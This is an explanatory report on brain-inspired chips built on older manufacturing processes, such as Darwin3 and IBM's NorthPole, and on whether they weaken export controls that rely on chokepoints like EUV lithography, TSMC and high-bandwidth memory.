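# Brain-inspired chips on older manufacturing processes and the limits of controlling AI through chip factories

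## How AI chips are made and why a few suppliers can control them

Brain-inspired chips, or neuromorphic chips, imitate some feature of nervous systems to run artificial neural networks on less energy. Some exchange brief electrical pulses, as neurons do. Others do arithmetic where they store a network's numbers, roughly as a synapse does. Research groups and companies have built many of these chips with manufacturing processes a decade or more older than those used for the leading AI processors.

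That age gap matters for policy because the United States and its allies limit which countries can obtain AI hardware largely through a handful of companies that make the most advanced chips or the machines for making them. If an older factory could produce a processor that does competitive AI work, those limits would cover less of the world's AI hardware. Whether this is possible depends as much on physics and factory practice as on law.

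### Layers and light

A chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The factory deposits a film of material on it, coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical (photoresist), and projects a pattern onto the coating from a master plate called a mask. Developing the photoresist uncovers parts of the film, which etching then removes. The factory repeats this cycle for each layer until the wafer carries transistors and the wiring above them. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each must line up with the others to within nanometres.

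Lithography, the projection step, determines how fine the pattern can be. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for lithography machines, gives the formula as CD = k1 × λ / NA. CD is the smallest feature the machine can print, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process and has a physical lower limit of 0.25.

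DUV immersion lithography uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm. ASML's *lenses and mirrors* explains that a layer of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, while without water it could not exceed 1. With these figures, the formula gives a minimum feature size of about 36 nm. EUV lithography has a lower numerical aperture, 0.33 on most machines and 0.55 on the newest, but its wavelength of 13.5 nm reduces the minimum to about 10 nm and 6 nm, respectively.

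The shorter wavelength is very hard to work with. To make the light, the machine fires a laser at falling droplets of molten tin. One pulse flattens each droplet and a second vaporises it, 50,000 times a second according to ASML's *light and lasers*. Most materials absorb EUV, so the machine has to direct the light through a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. Even the most advanced chips need EUV only for their finest layers, and DUV machines print the rest.

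A factory without EUV can still make patterns finer than the DUV limit by multipatterning. Siemens' *Introduction to multi-patterning* describes how engineers divide one crowded pattern between two or more masks, so that each mask has enough space around its shapes to print them cleanly. In double patterning, the factory exposes and etches the same layer twice. In self-aligned double patterning, it prints a set of lines once, grows a thin film on their sides, and removes the original lines, which leaves two lines for each one it printed. Repeating the last two steps gives four lines for each printed one.

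Making a 7 nm chip with immersion lithography alone takes more steps than making it with EUV. The extra steps add production time and cost, and small misalignments between exposures spoil chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* reported ASML's count of 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip with immersion alone and 9 with EUV alone. The count dates from 2016, before EUV was ready for volume production, and ASML had an interest in selling EUV machines, but nobody in the article disputed that immersion takes more steps.

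### What a node is, and what FinFETs changed

A process node is the label for a generation of manufacturing, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm. *The Node Is Nonsense*, a 2020 IEEE Spectrum article by Moore, traces the number to two dimensions that used to be about equal, the length of a transistor's gate and half the distance from one metal wire to the next, called the half-pitch. Each generation shrank both by about 30 percent, which doubled the number of transistors that fit in a given area. The two dimensions diverged in the mid-1990s, and the node number no longer matches either one. When Intel reached its 22 nm node in 2011, the gates were 26 nm long and the half-pitch was 40 nm. On the industry's road map, the 5 nm node had a half-pitch of 18 nm.

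Semiconductor Engineering puts the limit of a single immersion exposure at a half-pitch of 40 nm. The wires at Intel's 22 nm node were right at that limit, and those at 5 nm nodes are far smaller. Mature nodes, meaning 28 nm and above, therefore need no EUV and little multipatterning, while each step below about 20 nm relies more on one or the other.

Chipmakers also changed the transistor, a switch in which voltage on a gate controls whether current flows through a channel underneath. In a planar transistor, the channel lies flat and the gate covers only its top. As gates shrank, current began to leak through transistors that were supposed to be off, a problem that an article in Communications of the ACM dates to the mid-2000s. The FinFET raises the channel into a fin and wraps the gate around three sides of it, which gives the gate better control over the current. Intel introduced the design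 at 22 nm and other foundries followed at 16 nm, according to TechInsights' *FinFET Transistors*.

Better control of the channel saves energy because it lets a chip run at a lower supply voltage. The power a circuit uses while switching varies with the square of that voltage, so cutting the voltage by 10 percent cuts switching power by 19 percent. A 28 nm planar chip therefore uses more energy for each operation, and it also fits fewer transistors in the same area, so a brain-inspired design made this way has to make up for both disadvantages.

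### From ASML to the buyers of AI processors

Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, so governments struggle to keep them from a determined rival. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that hardware is easier to govern. Sellers can refuse to deliver chips, inspectors can count them, and a data centre with thousands of them draws too much power to hide easily. The supply chain is also extremely concentrated. According to the chokepoint argument, a government that controls the few suppliers at one stage of production controls everything downstream.

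The supply chain starts with ASML, the only company that sells EUV machines. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor cannot appear quickly. However, the Wikipedia article *Extreme ultraviolet lithography* cites a December 2025 Reuters report about a Chinese prototype in Shenzhen, with working chips expected between 2028 and 2030.

The next suppliers are the foundries, which manufacture chips that other firms design. In 2020, Taiwan's TSMC held about 90 percent of the foundry market at 10 nm and below, and South Korea's Samsung held the rest, according to figures cited by Sastry and colleagues. Across all nodes, TSMC's share reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the market research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and SMIC,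 China's largest foundry, had 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

Those shares count washing-machine controllers along with AI processors, so TSMC's own revenue breakdown is a better guide to the leading edge. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned 79 percent of its wafer revenue at 7 nm and below, including 33 percent at 3 nm (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). Orders for AI server chips kept its 5 nm and 3 nm lines full that spring (蘇, 2026, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*). Suppliers told Chen (2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*) that the company had grown more open about the bargaining power this gives it.

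The companies that design AI chips own no factories and rely on the foundries to make them. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs, the processors behind most AI, above 90 percent. A few large cloud companies buy much of the output and rent it to everyone else. An AI developer in a restricted country thus depends on a cloud firm or a chip designer, the designer depends on TSMC, and TSMC depends on ASML, so a cutoff at any of these points would leave the developer without chips.

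SMIC is the exception. It has no EUV machines, yet it used DUV with multipatterning to make 7 nm chips, including AI processors for the Chinese company Huawei. The lack of EUV therefore makes AI processors more expensive and scarcer, but does not stop a country from making them. Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) reported in June that SMIC's yields, the share of chips on a wafer that work, were getting worse as it moved to quadruple patterning. A TrendForce analyst in the article called lithography China's most significant bottleneck. SMIC's revenue rose 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026, but 蘇 attributes the growth to parts for PCs, supporting chips for AI servers, networking orders and flash memory, and does not list leading AI processors among the causes.

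### Memory as a second chokepoint

An AI processor also needs memory for its data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips mounted close enough to the processor to send it data through thousands of short connections. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply it in quantity. HBM accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip, according to an analyst's estimate in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. In December 2024, the United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China. Until then, Huawei had bought most of its HBM from Samsung.

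The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) constrains a country separately from lithography. Without HBM, even a foundry that had mastered 5 nm production would make processors that sit idle waiting for data. A chip that needs no HBM avoids this chokepoint whatever its process node, and several brain-inspired designs need none.

The chokepoint argument assumes, usually without much discussion, that competitive AI work requires processors from the advanced lines. Sastry and colleagues treat this requirement as one that could change. They list progress in hardware and algorithms among the limits of their approach, along with the incentive for restricted countries to build their own supply chains, and they advise governments to periodically review which technologies they control.

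### Why moving data costs so much

A neural network's weights are numbers set during training, and running the network consists mostly of multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results. A conventional processor stores the weights in memory, separate from its arithmetic units, so it has to move them to those units to do the calculations.

When a typical dense language model answers one user, it needs every weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and it uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists a peak rate of 3,958 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100, a 5 nm processor. If each weight takes up one byte, keeping the H100 fully busy on this job would require almost 2,000 terabytes of weights a second. The HBM beside it delivers a little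 over three terabytes a second. Most of the arithmetic units therefore sit idle, and speeding them up with finer transistors would not make the model answer faster.

Engineers call this the memory wall. *Breaking the memory wall* (2025), a review by researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech, attributes most of the energy use and delay in computing systems to traffic between memory and processor. Sending a bit requires charging a wire, and longer wires take more energy. A newer node does little to shorten the distance between two separate chips. Katti and colleagues estimate that the energy for moving data grows roughly with the cube of the system's size in a conventional layout, but with the square if small memories are spread among the arithmetic units. Making a system ten times as large would then increase that energy about a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold. The brain also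 uses more energy for communication than for computation. By their figures, its grey matter uses about 1.67 watts for communication and 0.05 for computation.

The simplest argument for older nodes is about energy. If moving data uses most of a chip's energy, a 28 nm chip that hardly moves its weights could use less than a 5 nm chip that fetches them from off-chip memory, even though each of the 28 nm chip's transistors is worse.

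A serious weakness of the case is that data centres rarely serve one user at a time. They group requests into batches, so that each weight fetched from memory serves the whole batch. With a hundred users in a batch, each weight is used in two hundred operations instead of two, and data movement per operation falls a hundredfold. Arithmetic then starts to matter again, which favours the newer node. Katti and colleagues think brain-inspired chips are unlikely to work alongside Nvidia GPUs at the scale of whole racks in the near term, partly because the chips lack the means to batch. They expect the chips to be used first in robots and sensors, where requests come one at a time and power is limited.

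### Three families of brain-inspired chip

Digital spiking chips have artificial neurons that keep a running total of their inputs and send out a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. Since each input is either a pulse or nothing, the chip adds a weight or skips it and never multiplies. It does little computation when few neurons fire. *Breaking the memory wall* describes a spiking network for estimating motion from camera data that performed about as well as a conventional one while using roughly a tenth of the energy. The spiking network had 0.27 million weights and the conventional one had 13 million. The energy saving is striking, but the network is very small compared with language models, which have billions of weights. Spiking networks are also hard to train, because the usual method adjusts weights by following smooth changes in output, and a pulse is all or nothing. The chips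 use ordinary digital circuits, which a foundry can make at almost any node, and Katti and colleagues place them closest to commercial use.

Analog in-memory chips represent numbers as voltages, charges or currents instead of bits, and they compute inside the memory array. Currents that meet on one wire add together, so no adding circuit is needed. The cells can be familiar types of memory such as SRAM (the fast memory inside processors) or flash. Analog components vary slightly and their behaviour drifts, which makes results slightly wrong, and converting between analog signals and bits takes energy. Analog chips are therefore not always more energy-efficient than digital ones. BrainScaleS-2, a 65 nm research chip from Heidelberg University that combines analog circuits with spikes, performs about one six-hundredth as many operations per watt as the H100, according to Katti and colleagues'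 figures.

Memristor chips extend in-memory computing with a new component, the memristor, whose electrical resistance can be set and persists without power. The same device can therefore store a weight and help multiply by it when current passes through a grid of memristors. The main types are RRAM, which usually switches by moving atoms or vacancies in a thin oxide, and phase-change memory, which switches a material between crystalline and glassy states. Factories can build memristors in the wiring layers above finished transistors, so a chip can gain memory without moving to a finer node. Foundries already sell such memories, but mostly in versions that store one bit per device. Storing many distinct levels reliably is much harder. HERMES, a 14 nm phase-change chip from IBM, achieves 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt in its fast, coarse reading mode but only 2.48 in its more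 precise mode. The H100 achieves 5.65.

Some chips that people call brain-inspired, such as IBM's NorthPole, keep conventional digital arithmetic circuits and place memory beside or on top of them, an approach known as near-memory computing. These chips belong to none of these families.

### Five tests of a competitive chip

Efficiency figures like these get news coverage but are misleading on their own. The table gives Katti and colleagues' figures for four chips. TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second.

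| Chip | Node | Silicon area | TOPS per watt | TOPS | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker2 (digital spiking) | 22 nm | 8.76 mm² | 6.4 | 4.6 | 0.72 W |
| HERMES (phase-change), coarse mode | 14 nm | 144 mm² | 9.76 | 63.1 | 6.49 W |
| Loihi 2 (digital spiking) | 7 nm | 31 mm² | 15 | 33.9 | 2.26 W |
| Nvidia H100 | 5 nm | 814 mm² | 5.65 | 3,958 | 700 W |

A 22 nm chip performs more operations per watt than the H100, but matching the H100's peak throughput would take about 860 of them. Together they would draw about 620 watts, slightly less than the H100, and use more than nine times as much silicon. These figures exclude the links between the chips and the memory needed for a large model. A country with limited factory capacity might care more about the silicon than the power. Operations on different chips also may not be equivalent, since some chips use less precise numbers.

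Each of the five hardware cases therefore faces the same five tests:

- Useful throughput: how many operations per second the chip completes while running an actual network. A peak rating counts for little if the arithmetic units spend their time waiting.
- Energy per operation, measured over the whole system where possible. Leaving out external memory or signal converters can flatter a chip enormously.
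- Weight capacity. IBM's TrueNorth, a 28 nm spiking chip from 2014, has 256 million synapses. Katti and colleagues put GPT-4, a language model from 2023, at more than a trillion weights, so merely holding it at one synapse per weight would take about 4,000 TrueNorths.
- Accuracy on a real task, against the same network on a conventional processor. Recognising handwritten digits is a long way from writing software, and small analog errors can build up as they pass through many layers.
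- Readiness for volume production, which means a foundry process that yields working chips by the million, plus the software to program them. A laboratory can pick its best device and tune it by hand, and a factory has to ship the average one.

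## Darwin3, a digital spiking chip made at 22 nanometres

Darwin3 is a spiking chip from Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and its partner Zhejiang Lab. The first chips worked in December 2022. In August 2025 the university announced Darwin Monkey, a computer that joins 960 Darwin3 chips and has more artificial neurons than any previous spiking machine. Darwin3 is probably the easiest of the five cases to manufacture. It uses digital circuits and ordinary on-chip memory, so its makers don't have to perfect memristors or attach stacked memory, and its 22 nm process doesn't need EUV.

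### How a spiking core handles a pulse

*Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the chip as a grid of 24 by 24 nodes. One node manages the chip, and the other 575 are neuron cores that each simulate up to 4,096 neurons. Each core has one set of arithmetic circuits that processes its neurons in turn, rather than a separate circuit for each neuron. Memory next to these circuits holds each neuron's state and connections.

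Darwin3 stores its synapses in tables. For each source of pulses, a core's incoming table lists the neurons that the source reaches and the weight of each connection, in 1 to 16 bits. A full list would soon fill the memory, so the designers compress it. If a source reaches all 4,096 neurons, the table lists the weights in order and omits the neuron numbers. If several connections share a weight, the table stores it once. Convolutional networks, which recognise images by applying the same small filter across a picture, use the same weights for many connections. Ma and colleagues report that these networks take up 6.8 to 200.8 times less memory on Darwin3 than on chips without compression. Language models would save much less memory, because most of their connections have their own weights.

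A pulse travels as a small packet that contains an address and no weight. When it arrives, the core looks up the address in the incoming table, finds the target neurons, and adds the matching weight to each one's input. When the time step advances, the core updates its neurons. For the most common model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the update is:

v(t+1) = p0 × v(t) + p1 × I(t+1) + c0

Here v is the neuron's running total, I is the input from the pulses, and p0 is the share of the old total that remains after leakage. The constant p1 scales the input, and c0 adds a fixed amount. If the new total exceeds a threshold, the neuron fires and the total returns to its starting value.

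Suppose that p0 is 0.9, p1 is 1, c0 is 0 and the threshold is 1. A neuron with a total of 0.5 receives two pulses through weights of 0.3 and 0.4. Its new total is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.15, so it fires. With only the first pulse, the total would have been 0.75 and the neuron would not have fired.

To send a pulse on, the core reads a second table, which gives the address of each target core and the matching entry in that core's incoming table. Routers carry the pulse as a packet across the grid and, if necessary, to a neighbouring chip.

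The core multiplies when it updates a neuron, but not for each synapse. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs and 20 of them fire, the core does 20 additions and a couple of multiplications, whereas a conventional processor would do 1,000 of each.

### An American foundry

Ma and colleagues prepared the final layout for a 22 nm process at GlobalFoundries, an American foundry company. They don't say which of its factories was involved. A layout follows the rules of one foundry's process, and another foundry couldn't make chips from it without changes, so GlobalFoundries almost certainly made the chips. eHangzhou's *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* (2025) calls them "independently developed" by the university's laboratory, which fairly describes the design but not the manufacturing.

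The design work also relied on foreign software. *DarwinWafer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system built from the same chip and mentions commercial design tools, including products from the American companies Synopsys, Cadence and Keysight. GlobalFoundries has to follow US export law, so the US government could have a say over any future order.

A Chinese foundry could probably make something similar. Darwin3 uses standard digital logic and memory, and SMIC already makes much finer chips. The university would have to redo the physical layout, pay for new masks and perhaps accept higher power use. GlobalFoundries' process is FD-SOI, a planar technology that puts the transistors in a very thin layer of silicon on top of an insulator. Engineers can adjust the transistors by applying a voltage beneath them, which reduces leakage and lets a chip run at low voltage without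 FinFETs. Ordinary planar processes don't offer this. Darwin3 is therefore evidence that a Chinese team can design a large spiking chip for an older process, but not that China has produced one on its own.

### What a newer node adds

Two other digital spiking chips help to separate the effect of the node from the effect of the design. SpiNNaker2, from the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester, comes from the same foundry and the same 22 nm generation as Darwin3. Intel made Loihi 2 on its Intel 4 process, which uses EUV and which Ma and colleagues treat as equivalent to 7 nm. Hala Point, Intel's largest spiking computer, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and 1.15 billion neurons, according to the review *Brain-inspired AI for Edge Intelligence* (2026). It has 128 billion synapses, according to Live Science's *China's Darwin Monkey is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*.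 The Loihi 2 figures below are these totals divided by the number of chips.

| Chip | Process | Area | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin3 | GlobalFoundries 22 nm | 358.5 mm² | 2.35 million | 100 million | 0.28 million |
| SpiNNaker2 | GlobalFoundries 22 nm | 102 mm² | over 150,000 | depends on software | – |
| Loihi 2 | Intel 4 | 31 mm² | about 1 million | about 111 million | 3.6 million |

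Loihi 2 fits about 13 times as many synapses into each square millimetre as Darwin3. The traditional gain from 22 nm to 7 nm is three doublings of density, which would account for a factor of eight. The rest could come from design choices or different ways of counting synapses. Darwin Monkey needs almost ten times as much silicon as Hala Point for slightly fewer synapses. The extra silicon is the main disadvantage of an older node for a spiking chip that keeps all its weights in on-chip memory.

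The effect on energy is less clear. Ma and colleagues report that Darwin3 uses 5.47 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per synaptic operation, which is the addition of one weight to one neuron in response to a pulse. They list 10 for SpiNNaker2 and 23.6 for the first Loihi, a 14 nm chip, although the Loihi figure comes from a simulation before manufacture. A tiny 28 nm chip called ANP-I uses 1.5. Energy use does not consistently fall with smaller nodes across these chips, so circuit design evidently matters a great deal.

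The chips are easier to compare on ordinary neural networks, because SpiNNaker2 also has conventional multiplication circuits. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, measured 4.56 trillion operations per second at 2.2 watts, or 2.06 trillion operations per second per watt. Lowering the supply voltage from 0.8 to 0.5 volts halved the speed and raised the efficiency to 2.77 trillion. Katti and colleagues list 15 trillion for Loihi 2, but that figure comes from a different workload.

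The new measurements also overturn the comparison that favoured SpiNNaker2 over Nvidia's H100. Katti and colleagues listed the area of an eight-core test chip, but the finished chip has 152 cores. By Scholze and colleagues' figures, matching the H100's peak performance would still take almost 870 SpiNNaker2 chips, but they would draw about 1,900 watts instead of 620 and use 109 times as much silicon as the H100 instead of nine times as much.

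Even these figures assume favourable workloads. SpiNNaker2 kept 78 percent of its multiplication circuits busy when multiplying one matrix by another, but only 16 to 19 percent in fully connected layers, where it multiplies a matrix by a single list of inputs. A language model answering one user mostly does this second kind of multiplication. The results also assume that all the weights fit in on-chip memory, and SpiNNaker2 has about 20 megabytes of it. The chip can attach up to 8 gigabytes of LPDDR4, a common type of memory that avoids the HBM chokepoint, but reading all of it once would take more than a second.

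### Darwin Monkey's capacity and energy use

eHangzhou reports that Darwin Monkey has more than 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses and typically draws about 2,000 watts. Azernews' *Chinese researchers unveil world's largest-scale brain-like computer Darwin Monkey* (2025) describes it as 15 blade servers, which works out to 64 chips in each.

For AI work, synapses matter more than neurons because they hold the weights, but news coverage of Darwin Monkey emphasised its neurons, whose number approaches that of a macaque's brain. The number of synapses has hardly grown since the university's previous machine, Darwin Mouse, which had 120 million neurons and nearly 100 billion synapses, according to eHangzhou's *World's largest brain-like computer developed in Zhejiang* (2020). Darwin Monkey has about 50 synapses per neuron, while the human brain has around 10,000.

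A synapse may also store fewer bits than a typical weight. If Darwin3 had as much memory per square millimetre as SpiNNaker2, it would have about 560 million bits, or five to six for each of its 100 million synapses. The 100 million figure therefore probably depends on small or shared weights. Storing a model with a trillion weights would take at least ten Darwin Monkeys.

Darwin3's energy use is hard to compare with a GPU's, partly because makers of neuromorphic chips have long reported results in different units, as Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) point out in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*. The two can be compared roughly by how much energy each uses to apply one weight once.

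About 5 picojoules per synaptic operation is a reasonable estimate for Darwin3. Ma and colleagues' figure of 5.47 may be too low for a whole system, because the formula in their preprint, *Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023), counts the idle chip, the enabled cores and the neuron updates separately from the synaptic operations. However, Zhu and colleagues divided the total power of a 64-chip system by its synaptic operations and still got 4.9. They also report a peak of 64 trillion operations per second at about 100 watts, which would imply 1.6 picojoules. The two figures cannot come from the same run, and 4.9 is the safer one to use.

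At 5 picojoules per synaptic operation, Darwin Monkey's 2,000 watts could power at most 400 trillion operations per second. An H100 at its peak rating uses about 2,000 trillion weights per second on 700 watts, or 0.35 picojoules per weight. Darwin Monkey would match that efficiency only if pulses reached fewer than about one synapse in 14. Spiking networks often need several time steps for each input, and pulses from all the steps count towards that limit.

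The comparison reverses when the H100 serves one user. It can then fetch about three trillion one-byte weights each second, so at full power it uses about 200 picojoules per weight. Darwin3 would use a fortieth of that even if every synapse received a pulse. The advantage would disappear once the H100 processed about 40 requests together, or fewer if the spiking network needed many time steps. Darwin3's energy advantage is therefore plausible for a robot or a private assistant but not for a busy data centre.

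### What the machines have run

Most published results come from single chips and small tasks. Ma and colleagues' preprint reports 90.17 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories, at 9.88 milliseconds per answer. A vote among five larger networks, with about a million neurons in total, reached 93.48 percent, compared with 92.98 percent for one network alone. On handwritten digits, Darwin3 scored up to 99.79 percent. These results are respectable for a spiking chip, but GPUs surpassed them years ago.

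The preprint also compares Darwin3 with an Intel server processor at finding a path through a maze. The server was faster on small mazes. On a grid of 700 by 700 squares, Darwin3 took 7.7 seconds at 1.8 watts, while the server took 11.3 seconds with a rated power of 205 watts. At 900 by 900, the server failed. The comparison is weak because the server ran a search with many recursive steps. A standard breadth-first search, which visits each square once, would finish a maze of that size in well under a second.

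eHangzhou says the full Darwin Monkey machine has run preliminary simulations of animal brains and a "brain-like" version of a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which did logical reasoning, wrote text and solved mathematical problems. Running a language model would be a real advance on recognising digits. The announcement doesn't give the model's size, but DeepSeek's main models at the time had 671 billion weights, several times the number of synapses in the machine, so it presumably ran a much smaller one. The announcement also gives no speed or accuracy, so the demonstration is not evidence that Darwin Monkey is competitive.

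Zhu and colleagues mapped a mouse brain model with 9.5 million neurons and 500 million synapses onto 32 chips, which nominally have room for 75 million neurons and 3.2 billion synapses. The model used only about an eighth of the neuron capacity and a sixth of the synapse capacity, so usable capacity can be far below nominal capacity. The wiring of the simulated brain had a correlation of 0.645 with the original. This is useful to neuroscientists, but it does not measure whether the system can do any AI task.

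Their system, DarwinWafer, is the main hardware successor to Darwin Monkey so far, and it still uses Darwin3 chips. Signals between separately packaged chips are slow and use a lot of energy, so DarwinWafer places 64 chips on one 300 mm silicon disc that contains only wiring. It draws about 100 watts, compared with roughly 133 for each of Darwin Monkey's 64-chip servers. The disc warps when heated, and the team had to press it against spring-loaded pins to connect it to a circuit board. *Brain-inspired AI for Edge Intelligence*, from March 2026, covers the series only up to Darwin3.

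Scholze and colleagues, who designed SpiNNaker2, wrote in July 2026 that demonstrations of neuromorphic hardware still lag behind mainstream AI. On a gesture-recognition task, their chip scored 92.04 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for the same network in conventional software. The chip's software could run only the first second of each gesture because it had too little room to store the pulses.

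### SpikingBrain and the need for conventional processors

SpikingBrain, China's best-known spiking language model, runs on conventional processors rather than spiking chips like Darwin3. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation released it in September 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. Its developers trained it on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, and its pulses exist only in software.

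SpikingBrain shows that a network with brain-inspired features can grow to a useful size, and that a Chinese team can train one without Nvidia chips. It provides little evidence on whether older factories can supply the hardware. Its developers reported that about 69 percent of the values in the network were zero, which leaves about 31 percent active. For Darwin3 to match an H100 at its peak, the active share would have to be about 7 percent, or one in 14.

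Training is a further obstacle. Darwin3 can adjust its weights on the chip with simple local rules, but Ma and colleagues demonstrated this with a network of two hidden layers, each with 100 neurons, that recognised handwritten digits with 96 percent accuracy. For harder tasks, they trained ordinary networks elsewhere and converted them to spiking form. Katti and colleagues find that users of most neuromorphic chips also train models on GPUs and then move them over. A country that ran its language models on Darwin3 would still need conventional AI processors to train them.

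## NorthPole, a 12-nanometre chip that stores weights beside its arithmetic units

IBM's NorthPole is probably the clearest case of a chip on an older process beating newer ones at running a language model. In 2024, IBM ran a small language model on 16 NorthPole chips and compared them with four Nvidia processors. The NorthPole chips produced each token faster than any of the four and generated more text per unit of energy. GlobalFoundries makes NorthPole on a 12 nm FinFET process, which is older but not mature, and doesn't need EUV.

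NorthPole is a near-memory chip that runs the same neural networks as a GPU and, unlike Darwin3, doesn't use pulses. Dharmendra Modha, who led the project, told the journal PNAS in 2025 that the architecture's mathematical potential drove the work more than neuroscience did.

### Weights that stay on the chip

*Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) describes a grid of 16 by 16 cores on 795 mm² of silicon. Each core has 0.75 megabytes of SRAM next to a circuit that multiplies a list of inputs by a matrix of weights. In one clock cycle, a core can do 2,048 operations on 8-bit numbers, twice as many on 4-bit numbers or four times as many on 2-bit numbers. Four networks of wires connect the cores and carry weights, instructions, partial sums and activations (the numbers that one layer of a neural network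 passes to the next).

Together the cores have 192 megabytes of SRAM, which their arithmetic circuits can read at 13 terabytes a second, about four times the speed of an H100's HBM. The host server loads the weights into the cores once, before the network runs. After that, only inputs and outputs move on and off the chip, through a separate 32-megabyte buffer. Because NorthPole reads no external memory during inference (running a trained network), it avoids the HBM chokepoint.

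NorthPole's arithmetic is only somewhat more efficient than a GPU's. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) rates 288 of the chips at 60,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 208 trillion each. A card with one chip draws roughly 50 watts, which gives a peak of about 4 trillion operations a second per watt. The H100 GPU's peak is about 2.8 trillion per watt when it has to use every weight in a network, and 5.65 trillion when it can skip half of them because they are zero. At equal precision, NorthPole therefore has a small lead over an H100 using every weight when both chips are fully busy. Its lead can be large only when the H100's circuits spend much of their time waiting for data.

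IBM's first published results for NorthPole, in *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time* (Modha, Akopyan and colleagues, 2023), were for ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made on a comparable 12 nm process, and its delay was 22 times shorter. Because the processes were similar, most of the gain must have come from the design. Unlike ResNet-50, a useful language model is too large to fit on one NorthPole chip.

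### Sixteen chips in a line

For the 2024 experiment, IBM shortened the design of its 8-billion-weight Granite code model from 36 layers to 14, leaving about 3 billion weights. Each layer ran on its own chip, and the output stage ran on two more. For each token, a chip sends only a few thousand numbers to the next chip, so the server's ordinary expansion slots were fast enough.

The chips work like an assembly line. The model can't start the next token of a reply until the previous one has passed through every chip, so serving one user at a time would leave most of the chips idle. IBM therefore served 28 users at once, in 14 groups of two.

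Memory limited the number of users. Besides its weights, each chip has to hold part of the key-value cache, a record of the earlier tokens in every conversation that the model uses to produce the next token. The dimensions that Appuswamy and colleagues give imply about 218 million weights per layer, which take up 109 megabytes at 4 bits each. A conversation of 2,048 tokens, the length used in the test, adds about 2.1 megabytes per layer, so 28 conversations add 59 megabytes. The total of 168 megabytes nearly fills the chip's memory. The chip could not have held 28 users' conversations with an 8-bit cache, or even the layer alone with 8-bit weights.

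The table gives the main results. The last column counts only the cards' power, not the servers'. IBM labels the H100's process 4 nm, although it is a refinement of the 5 nm generation.

| Processor | Node | Users at once | Tokens per second per card | Milliseconds per token for each user | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole (16 cards) | 12 nm | 28 | 1,772 | 0.99 | 42.2 |
| H100 | 4 nm | 1 | 406 | 2.46 | 0.58 |
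| H100 | 4 nm | 16 | 3,347 | 4.78 | 4.78 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 1 | 282 | 3.55 | 0.70 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 64 | 3,190 | 20.06 | 7.98 |
| L40S | 5 nm | 1 | 241 | 4.15 | 0.69 |
| L40S | 5 nm | 64 | 3,002 | 21.32 | 8.58 |
| L4 | 5 nm | 1 | 108 | 9.26 | 1.50 |
| L4 | 5 nm | 64 | 1,381 | 46.34 | 19.18 |

All 16 NorthPole cards together produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts.

### How the comparison was set up

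IBM's headline figure is that NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as the H100. That compares NorthPole serving 28 users with an H100 serving one, the setting in which the H100 is fastest but least energy-efficient. With 16 users on the H100, the advantage falls to 8.8 times. Against an L4, Nvidia's low-power card, serving 64 users, it falls to 2.2 times. Each L4 user then waits 46 milliseconds per token, but more than 20 tokens a second is still faster than most people read. NorthPole's main advantage is that it is fast and efficient at the same time, and none of the GPUs was both, so a service that can tolerate slower replies gains much less from it.

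The way IBM compared power use also favours NorthPole. IBM measured the power of its own cards but had no way to measure the GPUs at each batch size, so it used one fixed figure for each GPU model, 700 watts for the H100. Appuswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the GPUs' efficiency. An H100 that spends most of its time waiting for memory probably draws well under 700 watts. If it drew half as much, NorthPole's 72.7-fold advantage in energy efficiency would fall to about 36-fold.

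NorthPole runs on a clock and multiplies ordinary numbers, so a regulator can count its operations as easily as a GPU's. Kashif and colleagues mistakenly treat it as event-driven, and use the 72.7 figure to argue that rules based on counting operations can miss brain-inspired chips.

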